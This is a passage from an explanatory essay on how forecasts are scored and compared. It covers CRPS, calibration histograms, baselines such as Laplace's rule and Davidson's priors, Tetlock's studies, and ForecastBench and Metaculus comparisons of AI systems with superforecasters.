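A simple change from years to months causes less trouble, because it multiplies every CRPS by 12 and leaves the ranking on a single question unchanged. But when scores are averaged over several questions, those with long time ranges dominate. A question about a date within 50 years can easily produce a penalty of 10 years, while one about the next 18 months can't. Metaculus dealt with this by rescaling every question so that its permitted range runs from 0 to 1. The CRPS is then the average Brier score over all cut-offs in the range, and it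 can't exceed 1. However, the score now depends on the range that the question's author chose. For a milestone in year 3, Fay's rescaled score is 0.031 if the question covers 40 years and 0.012 if it covers 100, although her forecast is the same. Nane and Cooke (2024), concerned that a rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality, propose a version of CRPS that does not depend on the scale in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*.

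### Where the outcomes fall

None of these scores shows what is wrong with a forecaster's distributions. A high CRPS could come from distributions that are too early, too late, too wide or too narrow. One can find out which by checking where in each distribution the outcome fell.

The probability integral transform, $F(y)$, is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event happening by the date on which it did happen. For a milestone reached in year 3, it is 0.30 for Fay and 0.075 for Gus, so the event came at the 30th percentile of her distribution and the 7.5th of his. If a forecaster's distributions are right, outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles, so a histogram of these values over many questions should be roughly flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, include this histogram among their tools for checking calibration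 and illustrate them with wind speed forecasts at a wind farm.

The shape of the histogram indicates the kind of error:

- If the outcomes pile up at both ends, the distributions were too narrow and reality kept surprising the forecaster.
- A pile in the middle means they were too wide.
- If most outcomes fall at low percentiles, events came sooner than the forecaster expected. For AI milestones this would mean that the forecaster underestimated the speed of progress.

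When a survey gives only the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, outcomes fall into four groups instead of a full histogram. Out of 20 milestones, about 2 should come before the 10% date, 8 between it and the median, 8 between the median and the 90% date, and 2 after that. With so few milestones, the count before the 10% date will often be anywhere from 0 to 4, even if all the distributions are right and the milestones are independent. AI milestones are not independent, because one advance in training methods can bring a dozen of them forward together. Twenty early arrivals may therefore be closer to one independent observation than to 20.

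A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Like Ann with her constant 30%, a forecaster can produce one by giving every milestone the same distribution, based only on how long milestones generally take. Errors can also cancel out. If a forecaster is too early on language tasks and too late on robotics, the two lopsided histograms can add up to a flat one, so drawing them separately helps when there are enough questions. Milestones that have not arrived yet can't be included in the histogram, so an early check over-represents those that came quickly.

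## Which baseline stands for chance

A CRPS of 1.23 years is not enough to tell whether Fay forecast her milestone well. That depends on what someone with no special knowledge would have scored. Such a person could make many different forecasts, and the one a grader chooses for comparison is called the baseline.

### Skill and information gained

The skill score is the share of the baseline's penalty that a forecaster avoids:

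$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's average penalty}}{\text{baseline's average penalty}}$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, and one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0%. Anyone who does worse than the baseline has negative skill, with no lower limit.

The grader has to average the penalties before dividing. Calculating a skill score for each question and averaging those is improper, even with the Brier score. Suppose the baseline gives an event 30%, so its penalty is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% then expects the best score from reporting about 16%, because dividing by 0.09 enlarges a penalty more than dividing by 0.49 does.

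For the logarithmic score, one takes a difference instead of a ratio, since the level of that score depends on the unit of time. If the forecaster gave the probability (or density) $q$ to what happened and the baseline gave it $b$, the information gained is

$$\log\frac{q}{b}$$

averaged over the questions. Dividing by $\log 2$ turns it into bits. Yudkowsky gained 1 bit on the Olympiad with Christiano as the baseline, but he lost 1.6 bits against a baseline of 50%.

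### Yes-or-no questions

Ann, Ben and Cat each forecast 100 milestones, of which 30 were reached on time. The table shows their Brier skill scores against three baselines.

| Forecaster | Always 50% | Always 30% | Own forecasts, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 52% | 43% | 60% |
| Cat | 13% | −3% | 10% |

As Ann's result shows, beating 50% proves little when most of the answers are "no". The base rate, here 30%, is harder to beat. A forecaster beats it only if their discrimination is larger than their calibration error, and Cat's isn't. But nobody knew in advance that the rate would be 30%, so a grader who calculates it from the outcomes is using information the forecasters didn't have. With ten questions, this hindsight lowers the baseline's penalty by about 10% on average, compared with always forecasting the true long-run rate. The grader could instead use the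 base rate from earlier questions. If 45% of some earlier set of milestones had arrived on time, a forecast of 45% throughout would have scored 0.23, and Cat's skill would be 7% instead of −3%. The grader would then have to decide which earlier milestones are similar enough to count.

For the last column, one takes the forecaster's own probabilities and deals them out at random among the questions. Beating this baseline proves only that the higher probabilities tended to go to the events that happened. Cat passes despite her bad calibration, since the shuffled forecasts are just as badly calibrated. Shuffling is also a convenient test for luck. If a thousand shuffles produce a score as good as the real one 200 times, the forecaster may well have no ability to tell the questions apart. (This assumes the outcomes are independent, which AI milestones often aren't.)

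Two other baselines, no change and a continuing trend, use past values of the quantity being forecast. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad and 35 in 2025. For the best AI score in 2026, no change gives 35 and a linear trend gives 42, which several systems did score. For 2027 the same trend gives 49, which is above the maximum of 42. Before 2024 these systems had no score to extend. Beating no change shows that a forecaster knows something about when the quantity changes, but beating the trend is more impressive because it takes knowledge that the past figures don't contain.

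Both rules produce a single predicted value instead of probabilities, so a grader has to add some uncertainty, perhaps based on how far the rule's past predictions missed. Without that uncertainty, the no-change rule gets an infinite logarithmic penalty the first time a change occurs.

### Why dates have no neutral baseline

With two possible answers, 50% at least treats them alike. For dates, the obvious equivalent is a uniform distribution, but it needs a range. If the baseline is uniform from now until year $R$ and the event happens in year $y$, its CRPS is

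$$\frac{y^3+(R-y)^3}{3R^2}$$

Fay's own forecast was uniform over 10 years, and the milestone arrived in year 3. Her score is 1.23 in every row of this table:

| Range of the baseline | Baseline's CRPS | Fay's skill | Fay's information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 years | 0.50 | −147% | −0.7 bits |
| 0 to 12 years | 1.75 | 30% | 0.3 bits |
| 0 to 20 years | 4.12 | 70% | 1 bit |
| 0 to 40 years | 10.56 | 88% | 2 bits |
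| 0 to 100 years | 30.42 | 96% | 3.3 bits |

So how skilled Fay looks depends on the length of the range, which has nothing to do with her. Each doubling of the range gives her another bit, and a long enough range would make almost any forecaster look skilled. On a forecasting platform, the natural choice is the range that the question allows, but the question's author picked that range, often just to make sure the answer would fall inside it. Beating a uniform baseline over that range shows that the forecaster knew which part of it to look in, which is weak evidence of skill if the range is a century and everyone expects the event within a decade or two.

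An alternative baseline is uniform over the logarithm of time, so it gives the same probability to the periods from 1 to 2 years, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8. Beating it shows that the forecaster had some idea whether the wait would be months, years or decades. Over a range of 1 to 40 years, this baseline puts 38% of its probability after year 10, compared with 75% for a uniform distribution over 0 to 40 years. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the grader also has to choose a starting point. Fay's skill against this baseline is 57% if the range starts at one year, but 23% if it starts at one month.

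Both distributions are meant to represent complete ignorance, but they differ because one spreads probability evenly over the number of years and the other spreads it evenly over the logarithm of that number. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

### Counting the years of failure

Laplace's rule of succession avoids the need for an end date. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on every day so far. The same reasoning works for an event that has failed to happen $N$ years in a row. Assume that it has the same unknown chance $p$ of happening each year, and that at the start every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of $N$ failures in a row is

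$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N\,dp=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

After $N$ years of failure, the chance that the next $k$ years will also pass without success is $(N+1)/(N+k+1)$, which is the probability of $N+k$ failures divided by the probability of $N$ failures. This chance falls to one half when $k=N+1$, so the median further wait is about as long as the wait so far.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted 64 years without AGI, from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, usually taken as the start of the field, to 2020. The rule then gives a probability of $1-65/81$, or 20%, that AGI arrives in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036.

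He rejected this answer, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%, which makes no sense, since the choice of unit is arbitrary. (By 2020 the record of failure was long enough that the unit hardly mattered, and months also give about 20% by 2036.)

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year from other knowledge, such as how long ambitious technologies usually take. He listed 11 examples of successful research efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. If the first-year chance is $1/M$, the simplest version of his model gives the probability of success in the next $k$ years as

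$$\frac{k}{M-1+N+k}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $M=2$. Davidson's central choice, $M=300$, gives 16/379, or about 4%. He also tried measuring effort by researchers' working time, which gives 8%, and by the computing power used to develop AI systems, which gives 15%. Both are higher because he expected these inputs to grow quickly, so each year counts as more attempts. After combining the versions and allowing some probability that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He calls the result a semi-informative prior and his arguments for the first-year chance fairly weak.

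These estimates deliberately leave out any evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual figures on the resources spent and the news that there is still no AGI. That is a reasonable definition of a person without special knowledge. Beating this person's forecasts would show that watching the field had helped, which beating a uniform distribution would not.

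Davidson's model still isn't a neutral baseline. If AGI arrives by the end of 2036, a forecaster who gave that a 50% chance will have gained 1.3 bits over Laplace's rule, 2.6 over Davidson's 8%, and 5.6 over his lower figure of 1%. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, called it useless, arguing that a "first trial" at building AGI isn't defined clearly enough to have a sensible probability. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the 8%. But a baseline only has to be stated in advance and independent of the knowledge being tested; it doesn't have to be true.

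The date when the count starts matters just as much for narrower milestones. Fay's skill against Laplace's rule (with very short trials) would be 84% if people had been attempting her milestone for ten years when she made her forecast, and 33% if they had been attempting it for three.

### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

The best-known claim that experts are no better than chance comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book about a study of political and economic forecasts. Starting in the mid-1980s, Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He has put the number of predictions at 28,000 or 29,000. A review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, gives 82,361, probably because it counts the three options on each question separately.

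A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. As Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, explains, the "chimp" was a forecast of 33% for every option. (No chimpanzee took part, a point on which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) finds Tetlock insistent.)

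Tetlock's chimp stands for giving every option an equal probability, which is much harder to beat than real dart throws. With three options, the original Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three, so lower scores are better. Equal thirds always score 0.67, while putting 100% on whichever option a dart hits averages 1.33. Suppose an expert puts 90% on one option and 5% on each of the others, and the favourite turns out right half the time. The expert knows something, since darts hit the right option only a third of the time. But the expert's average score is 0.87, which is far better than the dart thrower's and worse than that of equal thirds. An expert can therefore lose to Tetlock's chimp because of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

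That seems to describe many of Philip Tetlock's experts. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he called overconfidence the major finding and said that events experts rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The average expert still did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, as Gardner and Tetlock report in their essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Formal statistical models did better than all of them.

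The average combined two groups that performed differently. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible, did clearly worse than the chimp. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves, beat the chimp and sometimes the extrapolation rule, though not by much. Even the hedgehogs had useful information as a group. Collins notes that when Tetlock averaged their forecasts, which partly cancelled their extreme errors, the result was about as accurate as the average of the foxes.

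The popular version leaves out most of this. On the book recommendation site Five Books, the journalist Kathryn Schulz describes the experts as "seldom more accurate than monkeys throwing darts". The popular version also omits the non-experts, Berkeley undergraduates who did much worse than the experts and worse than the chimp. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock rejects the conclusion that experts are useless. He says they know less than they think on some categories of question and struggle to beat minimal benchmarks on others. The study also wasn't designed to find out how good experts could be. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that the participants were anonymous and had no public contest to win.

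The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. According to Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, Tetlock left out "dumb questions", on which experts would have agreed and been right, so he showed only that experts are overconfident about disputed matters. Tetlock also divided the answers into sensible categories, which helped the chimp. This is the problem of the uniform range again. Suppose the growth question had included seven absurd options, such as growth of a million per cent. The chimp would have spread its probability over ten options, and its penalty would have risen from 0.67 to 0.90. The imaginary expert would have ignored the absurd options and beaten the chimp with an unchanged penalty of 0.87.

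### Are simple rules the fair test?

Caplan's criticism is a good reason not to rely on equal thirds, but it doesn't help the experts against extrapolation, because adding absurd options doesn't make a rule that predicts more of the same any less accurate. Collins, who accepts much of the criticism, concludes that simple extrapolation should have been the baseline. Anyone can extend a trend line, so an expert is worth consulting only if they can improve on that forecast.

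Simple rules have also matched or beaten experts in research outside politics. In one comparison collected in *Arithmetic models better than you think*, psychiatrists averaged 44% correct while a linear regression got 81%. In another, counting how many of 15 known risk factors applied to a prisoner predicted reoffending as well as a prison medical officer did. Such formulas don't need careful tuning, according to *The robust beauty of improper linear models*. But these tasks have many similar past cases that show which factors matter, whereas an AI milestone is reached for the first time only once. Choosing the 15 risk factors also takes expertise.

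A common reply is that simple rules fail exactly when a trend breaks, which is when people most need a forecast. Gardner and Tetlock concede a version of this in their essay, writing that even sophisticated algorithms "work well until they don't". They cite the collapsed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and economists' inability to predict recessions.

The reply is right about the rules, but it only helps experts who see the break coming. Suppose 20 questions each ask about a change that has a 5% chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance that none of the changes happens is 36%, and in that case the no-change rule scores perfectly and even an expert can't beat it. If one change does happen, the rule's Brier score is 0.05. A forecaster who said 5% to everything gets 0.0475, which is barely better. One who gave 40% to the change that happened and 5% to the rest gets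 0.02, a skill of 59% relative to the rule. An expert's advantage therefore comes from a few questions, and a short or quiet period may contain none of them. With AI, the breaks may also come together, so a lucky guess about one new training method could look like expertise on many milestones.

The right baseline also depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, which suggests that "no change" is a strong baseline for next year and a weak one for 2045. But he also said, in a class published by Edge (2015), that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the chimp on questions about five years ahead, and that those who do don't beat simple extrapolation.

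Extrapolation is a fair baseline only if the grader fixes the rule beforehand. A grader can fit a straight line or an exponential curve to AI performance, using the last two years of data or the last ten. Once the outcome is known, the grader can usually find a version that would have predicted it.

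## Comparing one forecaster with another

Another forecaster is the only baseline a grader doesn't have to invent. If two people answered the same questions at the same time, neither had easier questions or more recent news, so the grader only has to compare their penalties and estimate how much of the gap could be luck.

### The same questions at the same time

For each question, subtract one forecaster's penalty from the other's. Call the difference $d_i$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these differences over $n$ questions. Then

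$$\bar d=\frac1n\sum_i d_i,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

If two forecasters are equally good and the questions are independent, the mean difference between their penalties will fall more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero by chance only 5% of the time. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a well-known version of this test in 1995. It works for any penalty and adjusts the standard error when successive differences are correlated.

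Comparing two forecasters question by question can measure the difference between them more precisely, because a surprising outcome worsens both scores and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 334 Metaculus questions. The two best models had average Brier scores of 0.135 and 0.139, each with a standard error of about 0.010. If their scores are treated as independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.014. With a correlation of 0.9 between their scores across questions, the standard error would be only 0.004.

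Dan and Eve forecast the same ten events. Dan did better by 0.024 under the Brier score, and Eve did better by 0.039 under the logarithmic score. A ranking would report only those leads, but the test also takes into account their standard errors, which are 0.098 and 0.46, so either lead could easily be due to chance.

Having forecasters answer at the same time is the harder condition to meet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test of AI systems on questions about future events, set one due date for people and models so that both had access to the same news. The drawback, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, is that the outcomes may not be known for months or years.

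Metaculus ran a paired comparison in the second quarter of 2025 between ten professional forecasters and ten AI bots, on 93 questions about many subjects. It chose the bots by their scores on 255 other questions, since choosing them on the same 93 would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −20, with a 95% interval from −29 to −11. (Scores are in hundredths of a natural logarithm, and higher is better.) The interval implies that the score differences on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 42, twice the size of the average gap. The professionals had two days for each question and the bots had two hours, so conditions weren't quite equal.

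### Adding up logarithmic scores

One question earned Yudkowsky one bit from Christiano. Over many questions, the bits add up. If two forecasters gave the probabilities $q_i$ and $r_i$ to what actually happened on question $i$, then

$$\sum_i\log\frac{q_i}{r_i}=\log\frac{q_1q_2\cdots q_n}{r_1r_2\cdots r_n}$$

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, for the whole record. For Dan and Eve it is about 1.5 in Eve's favour. On the 55 yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus comparison, the bots averaged −14.8 per question, so the natural logarithm of their Bayes factor against the professionals is −8.1. The outcomes were therefore about 3,400 times as probable under the professionals' forecasts as under the bots'.

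A ratio like this only compares the two candidates, and both could be poor forecasters. *On comparison of expert* (2017) treats comparison as a separate problem, in which a tester sees several forecasters and a single course of events and must decide which forecaster is better informed.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each forecaster treated the questions as independent, or made each forecast after learning the earlier outcomes. Suppose someone gives 30% to each of ten AI milestones because they expect one breakthrough to bring all ten or none. Their probability for all ten is 30%, but multiplying gives about six in a million. A likelihood ratio calculated from a batch of AI forecasts can therefore be far too extreme.

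### How many questions it takes

Suppose every question has a true probability of 50%. Hal knows this and always says 50%. Ida is off by ten points each time, saying 40% or 60% at random. Hal's Brier penalty is always 0.25. Ida's is 0.16 when her forecast leans toward the actual outcome and 0.36 when it leans away, so she averages 0.26. The average difference between their penalties is 0.01, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.1.

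To bring a gap $\delta$ to 1.96 standard errors takes

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.1}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 384$$

questions. Even then, Hal has only an even chance of passing the test, because luck pushes the measured gap below the true one half the time. An 80% chance takes about 785 questions.

| Ida's error on each question | Brier gap | Questions to reach 1.96 standard errors |
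|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,537 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 384 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 96 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from lucky guessing. That fits the last row, and separating two good forecasters takes many more.

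Simulations also show that differences in skill can be hard to detect. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared a perfect forecaster with a noisy one and found that the chance of a statistically significant result could be below one half even with 100 questions. Lu cites a 2023 simulation in which the noisy forecaster won 24% of tournaments with 50 questions, as often as Ida would beat Hal. A commenter on the Metaculus simulation said that gaps among the top 20 in a recent tournament were as large as the largest gap it had considered, so real differences in skill may be easier to detect than it suggests.

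### When the questions move together

All these numbers assume independent questions. If every pair of differences has the correlation $r$, then $n$ questions carry as much information about the average gap as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Sixty-four questions with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 64/7.3, or about 9.

| Questions | Worth, if $r=0$ | Worth, if $r=0.01$ | Worth, if $r=0.1$ |
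|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 39 | 9 |
| 384 | 384 | 80 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 |

The total never exceeds $1/r$, however many questions the grader adds. With a correlation of 0.1, the grader could never show that Hal is better than Ida just by adding questions.

AI milestones are correlated because they depend on the same computing power, money and training methods. But correlated outcomes don't always produce correlated differences. The difference between two Brier penalties is

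$$(q_1-o)^2-(q_2-o)^2=(q_1-q_2)(q_1+q_2-2o)$$

If the first forecaster is more optimistic about every milestone, $q_1-q_2$ is always positive. Fast progress then favours that forecaster on nearly every question, and slow progress favours the rival, so even a long list of questions in effect tests only who was right about the general speed of AI. The comparisons people most want, between optimists and pessimists, have this problem. If each forecaster is the more optimistic one on about half the milestones, the effect of general speed largely cancels, and the record is better evidence of who understands the field.

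Tournament organisers can reduce the problem by giving related questions less weight, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes. Someone still has to judge in advance which questions are related, and nearly all questions about AI may be.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

Forecasters rarely answer the same set of questions. Lu's best model scored 0.135, where lower is better, which beat a human crowd that scored 0.149 in one earlier study but not a crowd that scored 0.121 in another. All three answered different questions, so differences in question difficulty could explain the entire ranking. *An IRT forecasting model* addresses this problem with a method from school testing, where statisticians estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together.

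The peer score used by Metaculus compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. If forecaster $j$ gave the probability $q_j$ to what happened, and $N$ people answered, then

$$\text{peer score}_i=100\left(\log q_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\log q_j\right)$$

A higher peer score is better. If three people gave the actual outcome probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, their scores would be 93, 22 and −115. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so a question that surprises everyone doesn't lower anyone's record relative to people who skipped it. The peer score adjusts for the difficulty of the question but not for the skill of the other forecasters, so the same forecast earns more among beginners than among professionals.

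Timing needs its own correction, because people join late and change their minds. Metaculus averages the score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. In its example, a question stays open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster who starts on the second day at 40%, moves to 70% on the third and to 80% on the fifth gets daily scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. (These scores measure the forecast against 50% instead of against other people.)

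A question that resolves early still counts until its scheduled close, with a score of zero for the remaining time. This rule keeps questions about AI deadlines from being easy to game, although it looks unfair to people who were right. Suppose a milestone will arrive either at the end of the first year of a two-year question or not at all, and a forecaster believes the chance that it arrives is 30%. If only the time before resolution counted, the first-year forecast would determine the whole score after a "yes" but only half of it after a "no". The forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 46% in the first year instead of 30%.

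### Adjusting for difficulty

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how ForecastBench compares forecasters who share no questions. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half come from statistical series such as inflation rates. Each forecaster's difficulty-adjusted Brier score is

$$A=\frac1n\sum_i(b_i-\gamma_i)+C$$

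where $b_i$ is the forecaster's Brier penalty on question $i$, $\gamma_i$ is the question's estimated difficulty, and $C$ is a constant that returns the result to the usual scale. On market questions in the main ranking, the difficulty is the penalty that the market price itself received. A forecaster who scored 0.20 where the market scored 0.22 therefore ranks above one who scored 0.10 where the market scored 0.08.

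The statistical questions have no market price, so a regression treats each penalty as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. This can compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions only if other forecasters link those sets. If a model answered both Hal's questions and Ida's, its scores show which set was harder. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, a model from 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who took part in 2024, so the comparison between them depends entirely on intermediate models that link their questions.

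Subtracting the market's penalty is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's published data, found that when the market's penalty rose by 1, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. An average forecaster can therefore look better just by having harder questions. But Dominus estimated that correcting for the mix of questions would change the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

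In March 2026 ForecastBench began to display its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index}=\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times100\%$$

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The superforecasters' adjusted score at the time, 0.086, became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%. The index makes the score easier to read, and any correction for difficulty happens before the square root. The index isn't the percentage of questions that a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but gets an index of only 51%.

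The index was first described as strictly proper, but that claim was withdrawn after two readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, and scoring by absolute error is improper. With ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to the honest one. Ten milestones that all depend on one breakthrough would behave more like a single question.

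Index readings from different months aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. Dominus traced the fall to the constant $C$, which rose as harder questions entered the pool.

### A human score from 2024

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had forecast only once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems had kept improving since then. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams do better than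 individuals.

The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded in its own announcement that the statistical link to 2024 becomes less reliable over time, which is part of this objection. It also described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another round like the last would only postpone the problem. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, had called the difficulty adjustment a serious attempt to bridge the gap.

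The small number of human forecasts seems to be a bigger problem than their age. On market questions, each forecast is compared with the market price from its own day, so age matters only if prices have become easier or harder to beat. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035, according to Dominus. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, beat it by 0.022, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. These figures can't show which is better or that the two are equal, and "statistically indistinguishable" often just means that there were too few questions. The objection about teamwork remains, because no adjustment for difficulty can estimate how well the same people would have done together.

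Both sides also saw a market price before they forecast. Dominus calculated that repeating that price unchanged would have earned an index of about 70.9 in August. The superforecasters' 75.6 and Cassi's 76.6 exceed that score by much less than they exceed the 50 earned by always saying 50%.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

As MacKay's football tournaments showed, an honest forecast may not give the best chance of coming first. If 100 contestants all believe an event has a 70% chance and all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance at the prize. A contestant who switches to 100% expects a worse Brier score, 0.30 instead of 0.21, but wins outright 70% of the time. Once many contestants have switched to 100%, someone who reports 0% has a 30% chance of winning alone. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl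 and Winkler analysed such contests and found that people who want to outscore a rival should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Even when everyone forecasts honestly, winning a large tournament is weak evidence of skill. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, showed that the more accurate of two contestants will probably score better, but that the winner of a large tournament need not be among the most accurate. Over 100 questions, Ida has only about a 14% chance of beating Hal outright. If Hal faces ten rivals like Ida, each making her own random errors, the chance that at least one beats him is 77%. With 100 such rivals, at least one is almost certain to beat him, even though he is the best forecaster in the field.

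The same thing happens on leaderboards for AI systems, where developers can enter many versions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters raised this complaint about ForecastBench. After Dominus corrected for testing 527 entries, none demonstrably beat the market price it had been shown, and 442 did demonstrably worse.

Metaculus now divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and pays nothing for negative totals. A close second therefore earns nearly as much as the winner. Metaculus considers this effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters if a tournament has enough independent questions. The number and independence of the questions matter because the expected value of a square is the square of the expected total plus its variance, so taking risks still raises the expected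 prize a little. With few questions, or with many that depend on the speed of AI progress, it could raise the expected prize a lot.

Jens Witkowski and co-authors proposed a more thorough remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Their competition awards one point per event by lottery, and a forecaster's chance of getting it rises linearly with their score relative to the others'. Whoever collects the most points wins the prize. Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's chance in every lottery, so honesty is the best strategy when the events are independent. But the lotteries add luck, so it takes many events before the best forecaster is likely to win.

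People who make public predictions about AI usually compete for attention instead of prize money, but the incentive is similar, because being remembered for one bold success is something like winning first prize. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns that counting top-ten finishes also rewards overconfidence.

### A crowd against one person

Many comparisons set the combined forecast of a group against a single person or AI system. The group has an advantage that comes from arithmetic. If $\bar q$ is the average of several people's probabilities $q_j$, then on every question

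$$(\bar q-o)^2=\text{average of }(q_j-o)^2-\text{variance of the }q_j$$

Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event happens. Their penalties are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average forecast, 50%, gets a penalty of 0.25, which equals that 0.31 minus the variance of the forecasts, 0.06. The more the forecasters disagree, the further the penalty for their average forecast falls below their average penalty.

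The third person still beat the group on that question. But the best member usually changes from one question to the next, while the group is better than average every time, so over a long series it scores better than nearly everyone. Nikos Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, says a combined forecast is usually more accurate than almost all the individual ones. Metaculus combines forecasts with a median that gives recent ones more weight. The formula doesn't hold exactly for medians, but errors still cancel in them, and they are less sensitive to one extreme forecast. According to Metaculus, this median has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

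A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) objected to comparing one language model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and suggested comparing one forecaster with one, or a crowd with a crowd. Metaculus did both in its 2025 comparison. The professionals' median beat the bots' median, and each of the ten professionals beat every bot. The distinction between one forecaster and a crowd is less clear for some AI systems, including Cassi's, because they combine several models and so are already small crowds.

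Averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If half of a group expects a milestone too early and the other half too late, the combined forecast may be very good. If nearly everyone underestimates how fast AI is improving, the median forecast will too, and adding more people to the group won't help.

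## Published predictions graded afterwards

The oldest evidence about AI forecasting is a set of predictions that people chose to publish in books, articles and talks, and that others later collected and graded. These people didn't answer the same questions at the same time, so a grader can't compare them question by question. Most gave a year but no probability. But the predictions go back to the 1950s, and they are the source of a widely repeated claim that AI experts predict no better than anyone else.

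### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The claim goes back to *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median for a group of experts. If someone had given a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

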